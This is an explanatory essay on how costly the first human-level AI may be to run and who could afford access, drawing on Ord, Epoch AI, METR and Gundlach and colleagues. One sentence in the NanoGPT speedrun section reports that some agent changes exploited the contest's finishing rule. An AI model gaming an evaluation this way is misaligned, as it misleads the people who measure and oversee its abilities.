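# Concentration of access when early human-level AI is costly to run

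## What does it mean for human-level AI to be costly to run?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the cognitive work of a skilled person across most occupations. This definition sets no limit on how much the AI costs to run. A system could match an engineer or a lawyer but need so many chips and so much electricity for each hour of work that only its developer, a few rich firms and some governments could afford to run enough copies to be useful. Everyone else would continue to hire people, even for work they knew AI could do.

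Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that for a while about $20 a month bought anyone the best AI system in the world. He compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else. Ord thinks that era is over. His reasons concern when in an AI system's life someone has to pay for the computing.

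### Training, inference and tokens

The systems at issue are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights through training, which uses compute, meaning computing power and the chips and electricity that supply it. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each guess. Then, in post-training, the developer refines the model using feedback on its answers. Running the finished model is called inference. It also uses compute, which somebody pays for every time the model is used, whereas the developer trains the model only once.

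In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared pre-training to an employee's school and university education, and inference to the time the employee spends on the job. A firm that wants a better report can hire someone with more education or give a current employee 1,000 minutes to write it instead of ten.

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments roughly the size of a short word, and sellers price their models by the token. OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens (text the system has already processed and can reuse at a discount) and output tokens. For the GPT-6 generation, it listed a million output tokens at $50 for Astra, the most capable model, and at 50 cents for Luna, the cheapest. Each running instance of a model is called a copy, and one set of weights can supply as many copies as the available chips can run.

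### Why cheap tokens can make expensive tasks

At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents. But work that would take a professional a day rarely fits into 500 tokens. Current models also generate intermediate text before they answer, such as plans, drafts, checks and failed approaches. OpenAI does not show customers these reasoning tokens but charges for them as output, and says there are usually between a few hundred and tens of thousands. At the same rate, 25,000 reasoning tokens add $1.25 to the cost of the answer.

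Customers choose how much reasoning to pay for through an effort setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels for the Claude models. In agentic work, a model carries out a job step by step with software tools. Anthropic suggests the second-highest level for agentic jobs that last more than half an hour and have token budgets in the millions. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, three million output tokens cost $150. The top effort level costs more, and Anthropic warns that the gain is often small on its newest models.

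The cost of an answer depends on the number of attempts as well as their length. A customer can have the model attempt the same problem many times in parallel and keep the best result, which multiplies the cost by the number of attempts. OpenAI's "pro" mode does more model work for each answer and charges the ordinary token rate for all of it, so each answer costs more even though the price per token is the same. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the model produced as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes and that a hired person would probably solve for under $5.

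Conversely, a task can become cheaper even when tokens become more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter essay from a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to roughly a third.

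### Running cost and cost ratio

Neither the token nor the task is a consistent unit, so it helps to measure cost against human work. *Running cost* is the cost of having an AI do the work that a skilled person does in one hour, however long the AI takes. The *cost ratio* is running cost divided by that person's hourly cost.

Suppose an analyst costs an employer $60 an hour and needs four hours to build a financial forecast. An AI builds an equally good one with three million output tokens at $50 per million, or $150 (leaving input tokens aside). Its running cost is $150 ÷ 4 = $37.50 per hour of analyst work, and the cost ratio is 37.50 ÷ 60, or about 0.63, so the employer saves money by switching. If the AI needs ten parallel attempts to get the forecast right, the bill rises to $1,500, the running cost to $375 and the cost ratio to 6.25. The only buyers would then be employers who cannot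 find an analyst, need the forecast tonight or have some other reason to pay about six times what an analyst costs.

AI bills can rise without the ratio rising, because longer tasks also take people longer. A forecast twice as long might take six million tokens and cost $300, but it would also take the analyst eight hours, so the ratio would stay the same. Epoch AI credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that what matters about a high initial cost is how it compares with the cost of people solving the same task. The ratio also depends on where those people live. If an equally able analyst costs $5 an hour, the same $37.50 gives a ratio of 7.5, so the same system at the same price can be cheaper than an analyst in one country and much more expensive than one in another.

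"Human-level" is a blurry threshold because AI already beats people at some tasks and fails at others. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, therefore takes one job at a time and asks whether the first systems to do it better than people will cost more or less than the human wage for it.

### Ord's argument about the first human-level systems

That paper, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October 2025, revises a February essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). The argument starts from a change in how developers improve their models. From 2020 to 2024 they mostly scaled up pre-training, with compute growing about fivefold a year. In late 2024 the press reported that even larger models were bringing disappointing gains. Around the same time OpenAI released o1, whose scores on a mathematics test rose when it used more compute on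 each answer. Ord asked what the first human-level system would cost to run if most of the remaining improvement came from using more compute on each answer.

If capability comes from pre-training, the developer pays an enormous training cost once and spreads it over every later use. The chips that trained the model can then run copies of it. Ord thinks the first human-level systems built this way may well cost much less than human labour. Their owner could immediately deploy them at a large profit, spend the profit on more chips, run more copies and repeat.

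If capability comes from inference at deployment, users or providers have to pay for the extra compute on every task. Each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of use by up to ten times, and Ord thinks human-level AI could initially cost more than the equivalent person. Having more customers does not help, because these costs "can't be made up in volume", as Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

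The appendix to Ord's paper has the arithmetic. The total compute that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the compute for post-training, d the number of times people use the model and I the number of tokens it generates each time. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord takes N as a trillion, D as ten trillion and I as a thousand. On those numbers deployment overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers, a mark that he believes commercial frontier systems usually pass.

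The parameter count N appears in both the training term and the deployment term, so pre-training a larger model also raises the cost of running it. Developers usually split a tenfold increase in pre-training compute evenly between parameters and data, increasing each about 3.2 times. The larger model costs about 3.2 times as much per token to run. A tenfold increase in I makes each use ten times as expensive.

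According to estimates that Ord cites, a tenfold increase in inference can substitute for a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. Replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training would therefore take between 10 and 100 times the inference. The bigger model would have cost 3.2 times more per use, so the net penalty is between about 3 and 32 times. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord uses ten as shorthand for this penalty. He supposes that a transformative system is two GPT generations beyond GPT-4, with each generation using a hundred times more compute, which makes the total penalty 10,000. A system that was on course to cost $1 an hour would then cost $10,000 an hour.

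That figure is illustrative and depends heavily on the gain assumed per step. Over the same four tenfold steps, a range of 3 to 32 per step compounds to a range of about 100 to a million. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Gains from extra inference also tend to level off after a few orders of magnitude, as Ord notes, so a developer might be unable to close the gap however much it spends at deployment.

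Ord looked for evidence of the shift by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early Anthropic reasoning model, with the model he took to be its base. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when he held the number of tokens fixed. The other 28 points came from reasoning chains up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the cost per use. On two further benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. This evidence covers one pair of models from one company, several generations old, and Ord had to guess which model was the base.

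Epoch AI accepts that inference costs recur with every use, but disputes that they will stay high, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has been falling fast. It also considers the public data too limited to draw firm conclusions about returns to reinforcement learning, the post-training method behind reasoning models. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect the first systems to stay expensive forever.

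### Inference during training, where the developer pays once

A developer can also spend heavily on inference before release. It runs its current model at great length, collects the best answers, and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, a step known as distillation. The expensive reasoning then becomes part of the training cost, and each later use is cheap.

The model case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. A neural network proposed moves and judged positions, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. The combination played better than the network alone but used far more computation per move, so DeepMind trained the network to predict what the combination would choose, put the improved network back into the search and repeated the cycle. Ord reports that after 40 days and 29 million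 games, the program with search had an estimated Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

By those ratings, distillation delivered professional-level play at a tiny cost per move, but play far beyond any human's still needed the search, which had to be paid for on every move.

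Nobody has shown that the cycle works as well for language models. Ord says it could fail because the gains level off early or because each round needs a larger model. No laboratory had visibly succeeded with it by October 2025, which he also counts as a warning sign. He expects developers to use inference both before and after release, and who gets access would depend on the mix. If a developer used inference to train a system before release, the system could be cheap enough for almost anyone to run. It could also exist without anyone outside the company knowing, because, as Ord points out, the EU AI Act's compute threshold brings oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market.

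### Price, capacity and permission

An actor may therefore lack access because it cannot pay, because no chips are available, or because the owner refuses to serve it.

The price barrier excludes anyone whose work is worth less than the running cost. Students, small firms, most universities and employers in low-wage countries are priced out first. Access widens gradually as costs fall. Ord, for 80,000 Hours, imagined a system that costs $10,000 an hour, then $5,000, then $2,000, with new groups of users able to afford it at each step. Subsidies would also widen access.

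The capacity barrier limits how many copies of a model can run at once. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many copies, and a customer with ample funds may still have to wait behind those who reserved chips earlier. Subscribers already face a mild version of this in usage caps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) advertised better results from fewer output tokens, so that customers could get more done within their usage limits. Caps on monthly plans are partly a pricing device, and subscribers can often pay to exceed them. In a true shortage, nobody can buy more capacity until someone builds more data centres or another user gives some up.

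Permission to use a model is separate from the ability to pay for it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), the same launch lowered Astra's prices and tightened its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and OpenAI said the safeguards might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. A well-funded security firm might therefore be able to do less with the model even though the price had fallen. An owner can also refuse all customers. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he worried less about unequal access through the open market than about a company deciding to use a million times the usual inference on important work of its own, or its home country's government wanting to do the same.

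## Will the first human-level AI be expensive to run, and for how long?

The length of any expensive period depends on the AI-to-human cost ratio when a system first matches people and on how fast that ratio falls. Nobody has measured either across most occupations. The available measurements cover programming, AI research, exam questions and visual puzzles, and existing models already match people on some of this work.

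### What an hour of programming costs

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, rates each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's headline figures show the best horizon a model can reach, more or less regardless of cost. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates what that performance costs, using a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent on its tokens.

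Ord defines a model's hourly cost for tasks at its horizon. If the model reaches horizon H(c) on a budget of c dollars, its hourly cost is c/H(c). At very small budgets, extra money lengthens the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly cost falls. As the budget grows, returns diminish and the hourly cost rises again. Ord calls the point where the hourly cost is lowest the *sweet spot*. At that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. At the later *saturation point*, it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%. Ord acknowledges that this one-tenth threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten.

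At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer on the same chart. Near the limit of what a model can do, its hourly cost is often 10 to 100 times higher than at its sweet spot. The last column below divides Ord's figures by $120.

| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost ratio |
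|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 | 2.9 |

These ratios understate the cost of using the models, because the buyer also pays for the half of the attempts that fail. METR describes a correction, proposed by Erol and colleagues in 2025, that divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. For o3 at its limit, this doubles the hourly cost to $700 and the ratio to 5.8. The correction assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success and that the buyer can identify failures at no cost. In practice, a model fails some tasks on every attempt, and an engineer may need an hour to find out that a program doesn't work.

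A possibly larger error in the other direction is that OpenAI's charted costs may be too high. Ord was puzzled that its models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. Judging from METR's page, the OpenAI prices appeared to still be estimates based on an older model, o1, and Ord would not be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between the companies. If o3 cost a quarter of the charted amount, an hour at its limit would cost about $88, less than the engineer. Ord therefore advises against relying heavily on the finding that some models cost as much as people.

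He also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind the headline horizons. But the sample of models was small and unrepresentative, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would be needed to establish a trend.

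### Larger tasks use more tokens

AI bills have grown partly because models now do longer tasks, and longer tasks need not raise the cost ratio. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point in reply to Ord.

On this view, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays flat up to some task length, then rises as tasks get longer. A better model keeps the ratio flat for longer tasks. Suppose one model does two-hour tasks at 5% of human cost and its successor does eight-hour tasks at the same 5%. The cost per task has quadrupled, but AI is no closer to being uneconomic, and the developer could repeat the gain. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 took this form. It allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to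 human cost. This remains a hypothesis, because Redwood's graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea.

Ord's hourly cost already divides by task length, so the objection does not undermine his ratios, but it does matter for how long a bad ratio lasts. At its limit, o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about four months later, cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. It should therefore have handled 90-minute tasks for no more than $120 an hour, roughly a third of o3's cost or less. The dollar amounts rest on the same doubtful prices, but an error common to both models would mostly cancel out of the comparison.

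### The budget at which a person becomes cheaper

The cost ratio also depends on how much work someone wants done on the same problem. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure of this called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this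 to $2,500.

METR then had six models work alone, starting from a March 2026 record, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 for each run. It retimed their solutions to rule out lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have achieved no speedup, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 reached about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept. Most of the changes were adjustments to settings, and a few exploited the finishing rule in ways that would not carry over to other models.

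These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% speedup costs a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120. If the speedup costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

The agents' diminishing returns matter more here than the exact totals. Human progress rose roughly in proportion to spending, whereas each doubling of the budget gave even the newest models only about the same small gain as the last. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more efficient set-up to cut costs without dramatically changing the horizon or raising the best speedup much. Cheaper tokens would not overcome the diminishing returns because, according to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running it twice does not double the gain.

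A horizon of zero can also have two very different causes. GPT-5 scored zero because it found no improvements. But an AI that could do everything a person does on the problem, at 100 times the price, would also score zero, because the person would be better value at every budget. METR listed a more useful measure for human-level systems in a separate note that month, which compares the cost of reaching the same score with a person and with an agent. This is the inverse of the cost ratio, and it still works when the agent is better than people at every budget.

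The test covered one problem, and the agents had no human help. The news site The Decoder noted in its report on the new metric that METR left out the newest models of the time (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5). Developers have since released stronger models.

### Prices fall for old results and rise for new ones

There is better evidence on how quickly a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three tests. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The researchers kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted the equation

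log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where price is the cost of running the whole test, t is time and β₂ captures how fast the price falls at an unchanged score.

They summarise the result as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year, but the uncertainty is wide. The estimated annual fall is 5.3-fold for the science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold for mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for software repairs, the closest of the three to paid work, is the least certain. It is 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes no fall at all. The rate also varied with performance. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

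Most of the fall in price came from better algorithms, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate lowered it about threefold a year. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4, and they attribute much of the rest to competition between sellers.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose three- to eighteenfold a year. This can happen even as the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, setting the new record costs ten times as much as setting the old one did. The test questions stayed the same, so larger tasks cannot explain the increase, and the cost of a record score rose relative to the cost of a person taking the same test. It rose from a very low base, however. Among the most cost-efficient models on the science questions, the median cost of a run was 8 cents. Gundlach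 and colleagues warn that if frontier costs keep rising faster than prices fall, access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets.

More recent prices show that small gains in capability near the top can be expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored one point above GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index of tests in July 2026 but cost about three times as much. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, scored eight points below Sol at about a fifth of the cost per task. Fable 5 therefore cost about 15 times as much as Luna for a score nine points higher.

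In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI also estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Its FrontierMath example, a threefold fall in eight months, is equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch notes that every model in Ord's analysis was state of the art at release, so his figures cannot show what the same performance costs later. Suppose the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the price then fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

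Epoch AI expects the savings to come from distilling large models into smaller ones, shorter reasoning and better chips. It also gives reasons why these savings might shrink. There may be a minimum size below which a model cannot be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may be falling faster than the price of real work.

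### ARC-AGI-1, from 900 times the human price to a tenth

The puzzles o3 attempted in December 2024 come from a test called ARC-AGI-1 and allow a direct comparison with human cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

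The costs of the AI runs are estimates, because o3-preview was never on sale. Sherwood News reported that ARC Prize first put the larger run at about $3,400 per puzzle and then, using prices for OpenAI's o1-pro, at up to $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize revised its figures using the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. This puts the smaller run at $26 per puzzle and the larger one, which used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, at $4,560. The cost ratios are therefore about 5 and 900.

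By early 2026, AI could do the same test for about a tenth of what a person costs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes ARC Prize's result for Google's model, which scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle. That score was higher than the $4,560 run's, and the cost per puzzle had fallen almost 9,000-fold in a little over a year.

That rate is a poor guide to other work. The larger o3-preview run was meant to show how high the score could go, and it used about 172 times the compute of the cheaper setting to gain the last 12 percentage points. Comparing the cheaper setting with a later model of similar ability gives a slower decline. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 a puzzle, about a fiftieth of what o3-preview had cost eleven months earlier. Even this is much faster than five to ten times a year. ARC-AGI-1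 was a famous target, and OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles, a kind of practice set that skilled jobs don't have.

On newer tests, cheap models again score far below expensive ones. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2026, at 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Claude Fable 5.2, which followed a month later, scored almost 98% on the games.

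### How long the expensive period would last

Suppose a system arrives with a cost ratio of R, and the price of the same capability then falls by a factor of f every year. After t years the ratio is R/fᵗ. The expensive period ends when that equals 1, which gives

t = ln(R) / ln(f)

A system that starts at 100 times the cost of a person takes 2.0 years (4.61 ÷ 2.30) to match that person's cost if prices fall tenfold a year, and 2.9 years (4.61 ÷ 1.61) if they fall fivefold. The threefold column below covers the case where algorithms keep improving at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, but chips get no cheaper and sellers keep their margins.

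| Cost ratio on arrival | Threefold fall a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Ord's illustrative system costs $10,000 an hour, about 83 times as much as an engineer who costs $120 an hour. It would become cheaper than the engineer after 1.9 years if its cost fell tenfold each year, or after 2.7 years if it fell fivefold. Becoming cheaper than an equally able person who costs $5 an hour would take another 1.4 years at the faster rate, or 2.0 years at the slower one.

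The length of the expensive period depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio R, so even a large error in R has a limited effect. If R is ten times higher than expected, the period lengthens by a year at the faster rate and 1.4 years at the slower one. An error in the rate can matter more. A system that starts at a ratio of 100 stays expensive for 1.9 years at one end of the confidence interval for the science questions and 5.1 years at the other.

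The measured starting ratios of AI cost to human cost range from far below 1, for programming agents at their most cost-effective, to about 3 for o3 at its limit and about 900 for the o3-preview demonstration on ARC-AGI-1. The programming figures are probably the better guide to a commercial product, since few customers would pay 900 times the human price, while the ARC-AGI-1 figure better indicates what it costs a developer to first show that something is possible. With starting ratios of 3 to 900 and prices falling five- to tenfold a year, the expensive period would last between about six months and four years. There may be no expensive period if the first system starts with a ratio below 1.

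### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that prices follow the cost of computing, but they may not during a chip shortage, when customers bid against each other for limited capacity. An hour of AI work could then take a tenth of the compute it took a year earlier and still cost the customer the same. Human-level AI could itself cause such a shortage, because each efficiency gain would make it worth using for more jobs. An owner with no close rival could also keep the price just below the wage of the workers the AI replaces, or charge more than that wage to customers in a hurry.

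The yearly fall in cost could also slow down for the reasons Epoch AI gives, or speed up if AI systems become good at making themselves more efficient. Changes in wages would affect the cost ratio too. If employers need fewer analysts and analysts' pay halves, the ratio doubles even if the AI costs the same to run.

Some work has no finite cost ratio because an AI cannot do it at any budget. In the NanoGPT test, this inability was a bigger obstacle than price. An AI might therefore become cheap to use for most of an engineer's job while the firm still has to employ the engineer for the rest.

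The formula also tracks a fixed level of capability, but buyers often compete with one another. A law firm may be content with a system that matches a good lawyer, and for that firm the expensive period ends when the price drops below a lawyer's fee. A hedge fund or an army may need the best system available. If the cost of frontier results keeps rising as Gundlach and colleagues found, the best system could stay expensive for years after ordinary human-level AI becomes cheap.

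## How many copies could run, and who could pay for them?

In a chip shortage, the price of an hour of AI work depends on how many copies the available chips can run and how much buyers will pay. Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter essay *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates the supply.

### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens per second the world could produce if every Nvidia Blackwell chip sold by the end of 2025 ran the same model. Blackwell was Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and the total comes to about 3.4 million chips in racks of 72, or roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot that has about a trillion parameters and performs about as well as GPT-5 did in August 2025.

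A rack handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the input tokens together, at a speed limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It then generates the output one token at a time. For each token, it reads the model's weights and stored results for the text so far from memory, so the limit is usually how fast it can move data. One reading of the weights can serve many users, which makes it much cheaper to serve hundreds of people together than separately. The saving runs out at about 870 simultaneous users per rack when each request has 8,000 input tokens, and at about 130 when each has 25,000.

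Real hardware falls short of its specifications, so Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to fit 111 test runs of a near-identical model. On short requests, this cut the estimated output of a rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The worldwide totals depend heavily on how much input text the model processes for every 1,000 tokens it generates.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Typical use | Output tokens a second, worldwide |
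|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Average coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent sessions | 0.5 billion |

Agents that work on a project for hours build up long inputs, so human-level work would probably fall in the lower two rows.

### From tokens to copies

If one developer holds a tenth of these chips and its model handles inputs of the middle length, the developer can produce 600 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, the developer can run about 17 million separate streams of output at once (600 million ÷ 35).

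If one stream can do a person's job, the developer can run 17 million human-level copies. If each copy needs 100 parallel streams, the developer can run 170,000 copies, and if each needs 10,000 streams, it can run 1,700. The extra inference could instead make each copy slower without reducing the number of copies. Ord points out that either way, the days of human work done per day fall by the same amount.

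The number of streams also determines the price. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 in coding work, or about $12 per million output tokens, including the cost of the input. At that price, a stream producing 126,000 tokens an hour costs about $1.50 an hour.

| Streams per copy | Copies | Price of one copy for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | $1.50 |
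| 100 | 170,000 | $150 |
| 10,000 | 1,700 | $15,000 |

If a copy works at a person's pace, the 100-stream version costs slightly more than METR's $120-an-hour engineer. The 10,000-stream version costs more than the $10,000-an-hour system in Ord's illustration.

One company could realistically hold a tenth of the Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. Over the year, about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference and half to research and training. A tenth of the Blackwell chips is equivalent to about 0.8 million H100s, close to the half that OpenAI used for inference. By this measure, OpenAI could run roughly twice as many copies if it stopped research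 and training and used that compute for inference.

It is much harder to estimate how many streams would be needed to do one person's job. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts a day of human work into GPT-5 tokens in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on these, equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. By the second method, a stream that runs around the clock and produces 3 million tokens a day would do between 0.4 and 4 days of human work daily, at least on tasks within GPT-5's ability. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

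One stream per copy is therefore plausible for work that AI can already do. The 100 and 10,000 in the table are illustrative values for how much more inference the first human-level system might need, and nobody has measured the actual number.

Other assumptions could change every row of the table. With the longest inputs, the developer would have 1.4 million streams instead of 17 million. Frontier models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would reduce the number further. The number would be higher if the estimate included the 60% of computing power that is not Blackwell and everything installed since 2025.

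Chip costs suggest that the capacity estimate is generous. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had about a million H100 units on average. At that rate, a stream would cost about 8 cents an hour if the chips always ran at the estimated speed. Customers pay almost 20 times as much for Kimi K2.6, even though Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells it at close to cost. The gap may arise because real data centres, with older chips and quiet hours, produce far fewer tokens than the estimate assumes. Moonshot's margins may also be larger than they seem, in which case a developer running copies on its own chips would pay much less than the prices in the table.

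### Demand may be growing faster than supply

Epoch AI expects the number of tokens the world can produce with a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with total computing power. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers. If both trends continued for a year, demand would almost triple relative to supply.

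Software engineers' use of AI shows how large demand could become. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at these two companies, they would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could produce only 0.5 billion a second with the longest inputs.

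The tenfold figure is a weak measure of demand for the best models, because it counts a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a large model. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them. What companies pay for chips is more direct evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026. Anthropic had also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another.

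The number of copies at a fixed level of capability can grow faster than the supply of chips, because each copy needs less compute as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvement at about threefold a year. If computing power also grew 3.4-fold a year, the number of copies would grow about tenfold a year, from 1,700 to 17,000 after one year and 170,000 after two. Growth could be even faster, because Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, compared with the five- to tenfold that Gundlach and colleagues found. However, part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so multiplying it by the growth in chip supply would count some progress twice.

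### What consumers could pay

Ord estimates that many people now pay about $1 a day for AI. He thinks most people would pay no more than about $10 a day in the near future, because that comes to $3,650 a year, much more than they spend on a computer and a phone. He allows for perhaps $30 a day, roughly the cost of owning a car, but only if people used AI much more.

At the prices in the table, $10 buys more than six hours of a copy that needs one stream, four minutes of a copy that needs 100, or about two seconds of a copy that needs 10,000. If a copy needs 100 streams, consumers could still afford brief consultations, since a minute would cost $2.50 and many people would gladly pay that for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They could not afford to have the copy manage their finances or teach their child every afternoon.

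Ord doubts that most users' willingness to pay will rise as fast as the amount of inference used for each answer. It could rise if the answers become more valuable, for example if an AI that used to draft emails can handle a whole legal dispute. He grants that customers in some industries, possibly including coding, might pay 100 or 1,000 times more for a somewhat more capable system, but he is sceptical of this too.

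### Work worth many times a skilled wage

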